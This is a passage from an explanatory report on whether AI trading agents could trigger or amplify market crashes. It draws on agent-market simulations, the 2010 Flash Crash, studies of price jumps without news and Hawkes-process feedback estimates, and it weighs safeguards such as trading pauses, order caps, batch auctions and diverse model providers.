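An agent's instructions can also change its response. In another test, Wang and Saxena told each agent to act as one of five types of investor, such as a long-term saver or a momentum trader who follows trends. Fewer agents sold on the headline, and the market crashed in only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents. But Luna agents, which had not responded to price changes, sold into falling markets when told to be momentum traders. With 400 Luna agents, the moderate outside sale led to a crash in every run, compared with none before.

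### Controls that removed the effect

Wang and Saxena tested three controls with 400 agents. The first, which does not use a language model, freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in the price. With this control, the price fell by an average of only 1.1% after the headline. After both outside sales, it fell no further than it would have without agents.

The second control stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. This removed the agents' effect after the larger outside sale and most of their effect after the smaller one. It worked less well after the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed.

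The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This prevented the headline crash but made no difference to the outside sales, where the agents were reacting to prices.

Stop-loss orders, a common safety device, destabilized the market. These orders sell automatically once a loss reaches a set level, here 3%. When the agents used them, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of automatic sales pushed more agents past the 3% limit. If all 400 agents sell at once, their orders lower the price by $48, before counting any rise in price impact. A loss limit can therefore cause a crash if it makes agents sell, though it can protect the market if it makes them stop trading instead.

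The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. But with 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall after the 2010-sized sale from 17.3% to 12.9%.

The controls also helped after true news. When the share's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of that value.

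These results are somewhat tidier than a real market's would be, because the value traders always price the share correctly, at $100, and never run out of money. The price therefore recovers within minutes of every crash. If buyers also became unsure of the value, a freeze might only postpone the fall.

### Runs without a trigger

Under the zero-shock test, the crashes after the outside sales count as amplification, because the agents have nothing to react to without the sale and the price recovers once it ends. In the headline crash, the agents all draw the same wrong conclusion, and the market can't absorb their orders in four minutes. If the same 400 agents sold at random times over the hour, they would sell about 33 shares a second and lower the price by roughly 0.4%.

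Wang and Saxena ran calm hours with no trigger only to measure how often the automatic freeze would start by mistake. With 400 agents, it started 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek and 2.4 times for Gemini, while Luna didn't trade at all. These false alarms aren't small crises, because under the market's settings the freeze starts after a fall of about 15 cents within a minute, and one agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents. Wang and Saxena don't report how far prices fell in calm hours without the freeze, which the zero-shock test requires.

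Some simulators are designed so that a crash can't start without an external shock. *CrashGym* (2026), which tests how language models handle crashes, switches off forced selling and the market maker's withdrawal until a first burst of orders has gone through.

Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) comes much closer to a test without external shocks. Its market closely resembles the one in *LLM Trading*, with 20 copies of one language model trading a share whose value stays at 14. The only outside randomness is the dividend, which is either 0.4 or 1.0 in each round and doesn't change the share's value. Averaged over all 14 models and all runs, the price still rose above 14 and then fell back.

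The size of the bubble depended on the model. The typical gap between price and value, calculated from the reported squared errors, was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.03 for DeepSeek V3. An ordinary update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 was therefore enough to turn a market with a severe bubble into one with almost none.

The agents extrapolated from past price changes and traded on their forecasts. After a 10% rise, they expected prices to rise about another 1% in the current round and about 6% over the next ten. People who expect higher prices often don't buy, but these agents did. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged the agents' habits and larger when prompts encouraged them. Mixing two models in one market sometimes reduced the bubble, but in other pairings it was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Saxena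 and colleagues had found similarly mixed results among forecasters.

The rise in price is good evidence of an endogenous bubble, though fixing the dividend at 0.7 would make the test cleaner. The fall is harder to interpret because, as in *LLM Trading*, every share pays a fixed sum at the end, which gives the agents a reason to sell as that date approaches. The market also bans borrowing and short selling, so an agent that thinks the price is too high can only sell the shares it owns. Since all the agents could trade in every round, the experiment can't show whether slower or staggered trading would have kept the price closer to 14.

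## Crashes and jumps without news in real markets

Researchers can't run the zero-shock test on a real market, so they must infer what started a fall and what deepened it from records of prices, trades and news. The records for the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 are unusually good because US regulators could identify the account behind every trade in the market where the crash began.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

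The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their findings that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' timeline in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and add their own analysis of more than 15,000 trading accounts. The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

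At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

At first, other traders absorbed the contracts. Some were arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Others were intermediaries, who buy and sell all day and try to hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues call the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders. These traders accounted for about a third of trading volume in the preceding days, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Shortly before the low, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price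 fell further.

They also traded heavily with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators call this a "hot potato" effect. The high volume made the market look busy, although hardly anyone was willing to keep what they bought.

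By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange operator CME, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points of that drop took about 5 milliseconds and came from stop-loss orders.

The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the rally. The timing is consistent with this, but CME was defending its own safeguard, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

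Individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors, including some whose stop-loss orders had been triggered.

### How much the sell order explains

The strongest evidence for the sell order's role is its size relative to other trades. While the price was falling, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building positions bought. The fund group's program sold about 35,000 over the same period. Without it, long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced, if the other investors had traded the same way. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed the gap.

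The program's speed also seems to have mattered. According to the regulators' report, the same fund group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using manual trading and several programs. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then and about 20 minutes on May 6, which is at least 15 times as fast. This comparison is the closest thing in the record to an experiment on speed, but it is a poor one, because the market was much more nervous on May 6 and the earlier sale had taken price into account.

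However, the program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its contracts after the low. A large, fast sale therefore didn't push the price down once enough buyers had returned.

The data company Nanex disputed the order's role more directly. It argued that the fund group only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which does less to drive a price down than submitting orders that execute immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. If market orders accounted for half of the contracts sold before the low, those contracts alone came to nearly three times what the intermediaries would hold.

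Another possible contributor was Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, which is legally called spoofing. His orders may have made the market look weaker than it was, but about five minutes before the low he switched off the program that placed them.

In a passage quoted by the SEC Historical Society, the regulators concluded that automated execution of a large sell order can trigger extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program sells without regard to price.

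The program's rule also created a feedback loop. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, points out that the fast traders' hot-potato volume sped up the sale, because the program sold a fixed 9% of volume. If each contract it sold changed hands m times within the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09m contracts in response. With m above about 11, each sale would lead to more than one further sale, and the program would keep accelerating until it had nothing left to sell. Nobody has published a figure for m, so we don't know whether the crash passed this threshold. The program's designer couldn't have predicted this from the program alone, because m depends on how other traders behave.

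Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that the fast traders switched to a different strategy as prices fell. On ordinary days, their holdings rose when the price rose and began to reverse about ten seconds later. This statistical relationship held during the fall, while that of the slower intermediaries changed. Testing the fast traders' programs on a calm day would therefore have shown roughly how they behaved in the crash. During the crash, however, there were fewer buyers around them. In the price rule discussed for language-model traders, an unchanged trading rule can likewise become destabilizing when a thinner market raises price impact.

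Some economic theories describe crashes like the Flash Crash as endogenous because the value of the companies hasn't changed. In a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, keeping capital ready is costly, so intermediaries hold too little of it, and a sudden excess of sell orders can cause a crash without any bad news. Under the zero-shock test, however, that excess counts as a shock. The Flash Crash looks like amplification, since a very large sale came first and the market didn't keep swinging afterward. The feedback made the fall much deeper, but we can't tell from the records whether it could have started a crash by itself.

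### Jumps that no headline explains

In 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers examined how often prices move sharply without an outside cause. They listed the 50 largest one-day moves in the S&P index since the Second World War and looked up how newspapers explained them. Many occurred on days without major news. They also estimated that news about the economy could account for at most about a third of the variance of stock returns.

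Daily data are too coarse to match a price jump to the report that caused it. In 2008, Armand Joulin, Bouchaud and colleagues compared high-frequency prices of US stocks with news feeds. Neither company news nor market-wide news could explain how often or how far prices jumped. Unusually large trades weren't responsible either. Joulin and colleagues suggested that most jumps happen when ordinary orders arrive while there are hardly any orders on the other side.

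Bouchaud suggests why this might happen often. Market makers earn a small amount on most trades but occasionally lose a lot to someone who knows more than they do. When prices become volatile, market makers protect themselves by offering worse prices and smaller quantities. Each order then moves the price more, which increases volatility and leads them to pull back further.

The share of price moves that researchers can explain depends a good deal on how they look for news. In 2019, Jacob Boudoukh and colleagues used text analysis to identify reports with real information about a company. These reports accounted for 49.6% of company-specific price variation overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours. Companies often publish important news when the market is closed, so a study limited to trading hours will tend to find jumps without news.

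Other researchers try to tell jumps apart without relying on news. In 2022, Riccardo Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Michael Benzaquen matched company news to five years of order data for 300 stocks. After a news report, volatility rose abruptly and then faded. Before jumps without news, volatility usually grew faster and faster, and it took longer to fade afterwards. The difference was clear enough to sort many individual jumps by their volatility pattern alone. Cécilia Aubrun and colleagues later added other features, such as whether the price reverses after the jump. They also found signs that when several stocks jump within the same minute, the cause is often contagion between them.

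A jump without a headline could still be a correct reaction to information that researchers never saw, because news feeds don't contain everything traders know. Bouchaud replies that somebody with private information has every reason to trade quietly, because a jump in the price would destroy their advantage. That is persuasive for one informed trader, but less so when several learn the same thing at once, since each then wants to trade before the others. Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that such competition can push information into prices almost immediately. A spreading rumor could even produce the accelerating build-up that Marcaccioli and colleagues associate with internal feedback.

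A jump without news can still come from an external shock. For example, a fund may sell shares to pay departing investors, a shock that never appears in a news feed. The studies give good evidence that markets amplify small disturbances, but they can't show that jumps would still happen without any.

### Counting the events that events trigger

Statisticians have tried to measure the feedback directly with a model called a Hawkes process, which was designed for events that set off further events, as earthquakes set off aftershocks. In a market, the events are usually changes in price. The expected number of events per second at time t is

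λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate, which stands for news and other outside causes. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds φ(t − tᵢ) to the rate, and this amount fades with time. The branching ratio, n, is the integral of φ over all later times, which equals the average number of events that each event triggers directly.

Those events trigger others in turn, so one background event leads to an average total of 1/(1 − n) events, including itself.

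| n | Average total per background event | Share triggered by earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

As n approaches 1, the average total grows without limit, and the market is close to critical.

In 2012, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied this model to the E-mini. They found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which suggested that automated trading had made the market more self-driven. Their estimate of n also rose during the Flash Crash, but not during a sharp fall on April 27, 2010, which had a clear outside cause, a rating agency's downgrade of Greek government debt.

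Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Bouchaud disagreed in 2013. They allowed for reactions that fade over days rather than minutes, and found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On their account, markets had always been near critical, and automation had only made the reactions faster.

Faster reactions could be mistaken for stronger ones. Suppose n is really 0.9 and reactions take 20 minutes on average, with most coming early and a few much later. An estimate that counts only the reactions within ten minutes would put n at about 0.35. If the average delay fell to five minutes, the same method would give about 0.78, even though each event would still trigger as many others as before.

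Bouchaud reports in a review that studies using Hawkes processes and a related model of volatility all find feedback of about 0.8 or more, and concludes that volatility is at least five times what it would be without feedback. In the review's equation, though, the factor of five applies to the square of volatility, so the typical price move would be about 2.2 times as large as it would be without feedback.

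### Why busy periods inflate the estimate

The Hawkes model can misattribute changes in outside activity to feedback. The simplest version assumes a constant μ, but real markets are busier at the open, at the close and around announcements. When an announcement sets off a cluster of events, a model with a constant μ attributes the cluster to events triggering one another.

A shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014 makes the problem easy to see. It estimates n from the number of events in successive time windows:

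n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

If events were independent and came at a constant rate, the mean and variance of the number of events per window would be equal, and n would be zero. But if the rate varies, the formula can give a high n even when no event triggers any other. For example, if half of the windows have an average of 100 events and half have an average of 300, the mean is 200 and the variance is 200 + 100², or 10,200, which gives an n of 0.86.

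Filimonov and Sornette themselves later warned that shifts between quiet and busy periods can make a market look critical when it isn't. In 2019, Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette let the background rate vary over time and used a statistical criterion to decide how much variation the data justified. They strongly rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical.

This weakens the claim that n is close to 1 more than it weakens the claim that feedback exists. The correction can also go too far, because a flexible enough background rate can account for a burst of trading that was actually self-driven. The modeler partly chooses how much of a busy hour's trading to count as outside activity.

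Even with a perfect estimate of n, we could conclude little about self-generated crises. If μ is zero and n is below 1, every chain of events eventually stops, so the market can only amplify outside events. The model also ignores the direction of price changes, so a market that keeps overshooting could have the same n as one that follows trends.

The value of n also doesn't isolate how fast agents adjust. If everyone reacted in the same way but twice as quickly, each event would trigger the same number of others, only sooner, and n wouldn't change. Yet a market's stability can depend on how its speed compares with its delays. A larger adjustment fraction could raise n, because agents would trade more in response to each price change, but so could stronger extrapolation or a shortage of buyers. Separating these causes would require changing the agents' speed while keeping the rest of the market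 the same. Historical data contain no such change, because the traders, their strategies and the exchanges' rules also changed as trading became faster.

### No crisis traced to AI agents so far

As of early December 2026, no public investigation appears to have attributed a market-wide crash to AI agents. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor, said in June that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison. US lawmakers have questioned the SEC about such agents, but Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) describes their concern as investor protection. The best-documented failures involve single agents, such as a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip (Finder, *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*, 2026).

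US stocks fell sharply twice in November 2026, a few weeks after Robinhood began offering agents to all its customers. On November 5, the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%. *I told you so* (Kawa, 2026) links the fall to worries after the US midterm elections that limits on building data centers would hurt chip sales and profits. AFP's *Tech firms suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears* (2026) also links the selling, which was heaviest in Seoul and Tokyo, to the elections and doubts about the AI sector.

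On November 20, the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%. *The AI boom had a really bad week* (Nam, 2026) describes fears that the boom in AI stocks was ending. The Stochastic Parrot's *The same 3.7% AI selloff, and the causes the desks gave* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, counts four explanations across eleven outlets: high valuations of AI companies, the midterms, interest rates and a bad week for the chipmaker Nvidia. The selling in these accounts was about AI, but none of the four explanations involves selling by AI agents.

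Some details of the first fall would fit selling by agents, but they would fit other explanations equally well, such as frightened people selling at the same time. Kawa cites analysts who saw small investors selling on a massive scale, and trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was 160% above its recent average. Kawa adds that Robinhood customers' trades in single stocks didn't quite match the overall pattern.

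Reporters writing within a day of a fall couldn't have detected the agents' role anyway. The regulators needed almost five months and account-level records to reconstruct the Flash Crash, and researchers still disagreed about the sell order. Such records show which account traded, but not whether its owner or a language model made the decision. To work out whether agents deepened the November falls, investigators would also need to know which model each agent used, what it had been told to do and what it had just read.

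## Proposals to slow, stagger or stop automated trading

Regulators have to choose safeguards for AI agents before they know how large the danger is. Few agents trade with much freedom so far, but their number is growing quickly.

### How many agents trade, and who sets their speed

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, according to The Information. By the end of September there were more than 150,000 (Robinhood 2026), or about half a percent of the broker's customers. By Robinhood's count, the agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts described these uses as transactions, but most are probably requests for prices or research.

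Financial firms use agents widely but rarely give them broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Of the firms that responded, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

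Robinhood customers choose their agent's strategy and limits, and by default they must approve each trade. Waiting for approval slows the agents down and staggers their trades, because people check their phones at different times. Customers who turn the setting off remove both effects. Robinhood's planned Loops feature could synchronise agents, since thousands of customers might schedule theirs for the same time each morning.

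### Why traders don't slow down by themselves

Suppose 1,000 identical agents follow the price rule from the language-model markets, and together they move the price by 1.2 times any gap between price and fair value. The price overshoots slightly and then settles. If one agent doubles its orders, it earns about twice as much from each mispricing, while the combined response rises only from 1.2 to 1.2012. If all the agents double their orders, the combined response rises to 2.4, above the threshold of 2, so each gap is 1.4 times as large as the one before. Each agent keeps the whole gain from its larger orders but bears only a small part of the resulting instability.

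Traders also race to be first. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long price gaps lasted between the E-mini and SPY, which both track the S&P 500. The median time fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed. Faster trading changed who won that profit, so firms had to keep up with their rivals' speed. Sellers in a crash are also under pressure to act fast, because the first to sell gets the best price.

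An investor large enough to move the price has a reason to trade slowly, because selling quickly lowers the price it receives. A million small customers whose agents all sell together move the price just as much, but none of them would gain by being the only one to wait.

### What officials have proposed

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He did list herding as a possible future risk, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says AI risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and calls for more work on agents in payments and markets. In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility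 and threaten the supply of standing offers to buy and sell, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

The most concrete list of remedies is in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). In June, the deputy governor suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulated markets to learn which design features lead agents to herd.

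The summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats AI mainly as a source of cyberattacks, heavy borrowing and stretched share prices. In November, according to Business Quarter, the committee went further on agents, saying they could speed up the movement of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each one works as intended. The committee still considers their use in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The summary of the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

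These warnings are mostly about amplification and shared errors. How far and how often agents adjust in ordinary trading determines whether a market passes its stability threshold, but none of the remedies in Breeden's speech would limit either. The table compares the available controls by their effect on the feedback between agents and prices.

| Control | Effect on the feedback |
|---|---|
| Trading pause or kill switch | Interrupts a fall, but leaves the agents' speed as it was |
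| Limit on order size | Lowers the adjustment fraction, but only for large trades |
| Limit on positions | Caps how much an agent can sell in total |
| Speed bump | Adds a delay to each order |
| Batch auction | Lengthens the update interval and makes it the same for everyone |
| Splitting orders over time | Lowers the adjustment fraction |
| Different decision times | Lowers the share of agents that adjust at once |
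| Different models or rules | Makes agents less likely to trade in the same direction |

### Pauses and kill switches

US exchanges limit sudden moves in single shares with a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops all share trading after a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

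A pause gives slower buyers time to arrive, and the price steadied after the five-second pause in the 2010 crash. But the agents respond to prices as before when trading resumes, so a pause can't make an unstable market stable. A pause may also synchronise the agents' sales, since every agent set to sell can have an order waiting for the reopening.

Trading pauses can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. The pauses kept arbitrageurs from reliably trading a fund against the shares it held, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

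China introduced a market-wide rule in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. It is unclear how much this selling contributed to the falls in China, because worries about the economy and the currency were also pushing prices down.

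A kill switch that freezes AI agents would leave other traders free to buy. This worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulations, where other buyers never ran out of money. But if agents did much of the buying in a real market, freezing them would remove buyers along with sellers. An exchange would also have to know which orders come from agents, and according to Business Quarter, firms still need to establish which system started a transaction and on whose behalf.

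### Limits on orders and positions

An order limit can keep a crisis small without preventing it. Suppose the price rises by $2 when agents buy an average of one share each, and each agent buys 1.25 shares for every dollar the price is below fair value and sells at the same rate when it is above. The price then moves by 2.5 times the gap each round, so a price that starts $1 below fair value goes to $1.50 above, then $2.25 below, and the swings keep growing. If no agent may trade more than two shares a round, the price can't move more than $4 per round, and it ends up alternating between $2.25 below fair value and $1.75 above it.

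A rule that halved every order would work better here than a limit on order size. It would reduce the combined response from 2.5 to 1.25, and the swings would die out. A size limit affects only large orders, while the stability threshold depends on how agents respond to small gaps.

Position limits restrict the total an agent can sell but not how fast it sells. Robinhood's agents can use only the money in a dedicated account. This protects the customer's other savings but does less to protect the market, because many small accounts can still sell at the same time.

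### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US exchange IEX, for example, holds them for 350 microseconds so that it can update certain resting orders before a faster trader takes advantage of an old price. This gives traders less reason to compete on speed, because being first is less valuable.

A speed bump of 350 microseconds does little for stability directly. In the delay equation for agents that act on old information, a delay that short matters only if the market corrects at a rate of about 4,500 per second. It would make almost no difference to a language-model agent that takes minutes to decide. A much longer delay could make the market less stable. If agents correct the price at a rate of 1 per minute, any delay beyond 1.57 minutes makes the swings grow, so a two-minute speed bump would destabilise a market that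 was stable without it.

Budish, Cramton and Shim instead proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Arriving a microsecond early would no longer help, so traders would have to compete on price. This addresses the race for speed well, but it lengthens the update interval by putting all traders on the same schedule.

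Suppose each of 100 agents moves the price by 2.5% of any gap it sees. If they act one after another and each sees the latest price, 8% of the gap is left after all 100 have acted. In a batch auction they all respond to the last auction's price, so together they move it by 2.5 times the gap, and the price ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Competing producers can likewise overshoot when they all choose at once but settle when they take turns.

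However, the result depends on the kind of order. An agent can submit a schedule under which it orders fewer shares at higher auction prices. The auction then accounts for everyone's response when setting the price, and by the same price rule 29% of the gap remains, with no overshoot. Batching is therefore risky mainly when agents send fixed quantities based on an old price.

The risk of synchronising agents also depends on the length of the interval. If agents' decisions are spread over four minutes, auctions held every tenth of a second would divide them among 2,400 batches and hardly synchronise them. Ethereum's 12-second blocks are closer to the risky case, because users respond to a fee that stays fixed for the whole block, and blocks have tended to swing between full and empty.

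### A test with AI wealth managers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested several controls in a simulated market where AI agents manage people's savings. The market has 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from real US share prices between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, checks its client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices have recently moved a lot. Thirty percent have a loss limit, which halves their shareholdings after a 15% loss.

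Kohli measured how much of each five-day price move the agents caused. In the worst 1% of periods, they caused a fall of more than 0.6% when they held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a regulator watching only volatility would have missed the effect.

To see how much speed mattered, Kohli compared these agents with a traditional automated adviser that used the same market views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. At 5% of the market, the tail fall was 1.8 times as large with the fast agents as with the traditional adviser, though the uncertainty range runs from almost no difference to 2.6 times.

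The table shows what happened when Kohli applied various controls to all the agents at once.

| Control | Change in tail fall | Uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Orders spread over 5 days | −24% | ±6 |
| Orders spread over 10 days | −36% | ±10 |
| Different risk settings for each agent | −52% | ±6 |
| Moderate cap on agents' trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Tight cap on agents' trading | −59% | ±8 |
| 5-day spreading, different settings and moderate cap | −63% | ±4 |
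| Ten equal model providers | 0% | ±5 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | ±4 |

The tight cap took effect on 54% of days, so it effectively restricted normal trading. In the combined package, the moderate cap took effect on only 0.7% of days. Spreading orders over five days also left clients slightly better off, because their own selling cost them less. But Kohli didn't test how much one client could gain by selling immediately while everyone else waited.

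Simple theory suggests that spreading orders over several days should help with volatility targets but not with loss limits. Suppose a sale lowers the price by 10%. Volatility estimates use squared price moves. If the price falls in one day, the squared move is 100, but if it falls by 2% a day for five days, the squared moves add up to only 20. Spreading the sale therefore adds a fifth as much variance to the estimate behind a volatility target, while the loss that counts toward a loss limit is still 10%.

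The full simulation gave nearly the opposite result. When all agents had volatility targets, spreading orders reduced the tail fall by 19%, and giving agents different settings reduced it by 65%. When all had loss limits, spreading orders reduced it by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Kohli's explanation is that real market turbulence sets off most volatility targets, so slower selling can't stop agents from reacting to it, but different settings can make them react differently. Loss limits cause large sales, and spreading these out gives the market time to absorb them. This reduces the loss, which the simple theory had treated as fixed.

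Real returns drive every run, so the experiment measures how much the agents amplify market moves and can't show whether they would cause a crisis without a shock. It also makes runaway selling unlikely, because it assumes that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. When price impact was proportional to order size and every agent had risk rules, the tail fall rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market went from 5% to 20%.

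The effect also depends on the type of crisis. Kohli replayed past market falls with agents holding 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened the crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. The combined package reduced this to 2.5 points, but that estimate comes from only three runs and is compatible with no effect. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the low slightly shallower because they had sold early and began buying back before the market bottomed.

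The model runs in daily steps, so it can't simulate crashes that last minutes. It also leaves out traders who might notice slow, predictable selling and sell ahead of it. Their selling would reduce the benefit of spreading orders over time.

In a real market, a cap tied to live volume could also loosen as agents trade more. The cap takes effect once their combined trading passes a set share of a day's volume, and their own trades add to that volume. The model leaves out this effect because its volume doesn't depend on how much the agents trade. Rising volume sped up the sell program in the 2010 crash in a similar way.

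No single broker could enforce a cap on all agents, because several rivals offer related services, including Webull, eToro and Coinbase, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Kohli proposes that brokers combine encrypted totals of their customers' trades, with random noise added to protect privacy. This worked as well as exact totals with 10 million customers, but with 100,000 customers and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

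### Different models or different rules

Using more AI providers had no measurable effect on the tail fall. One reason is that models from different providers tend to agree. Kohli calculates how many independent investors a very large group of agents is equivalent to:

1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H)]

In this formula, h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from individual clients' circumstances, c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. The concentration of chatbot use in September 2026 gives H = 0.66. With h = 0.4 and c = 0.48, the answer is then about 2. If no two clients shared a provider, it would rise only to 3.5.

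Kohli found a more basic reason, which is that the agents' views mostly led them to sell one share and buy another, and this hardly moves the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came from the agents' risk rules. This result follows partly from the model's design, because agents have the same risk rules whichever provider they use. Wang and Saxena found that mixing language models can soften a fall when the models react differently to falling prices.

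Diversity among providers helped more when a single provider failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. Prices fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false view, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% whether or not the market was concentrated.

Brokers can also reduce diversity without meaning to. Robinhood's customers can choose between models from several companies, but OpenAI's GPT-Luna is free until the end of 2026. If it behaves like the version of Luna that Wang and Saxena tested, agents that use it will mostly ignore falling prices but sell together after a bad headline.
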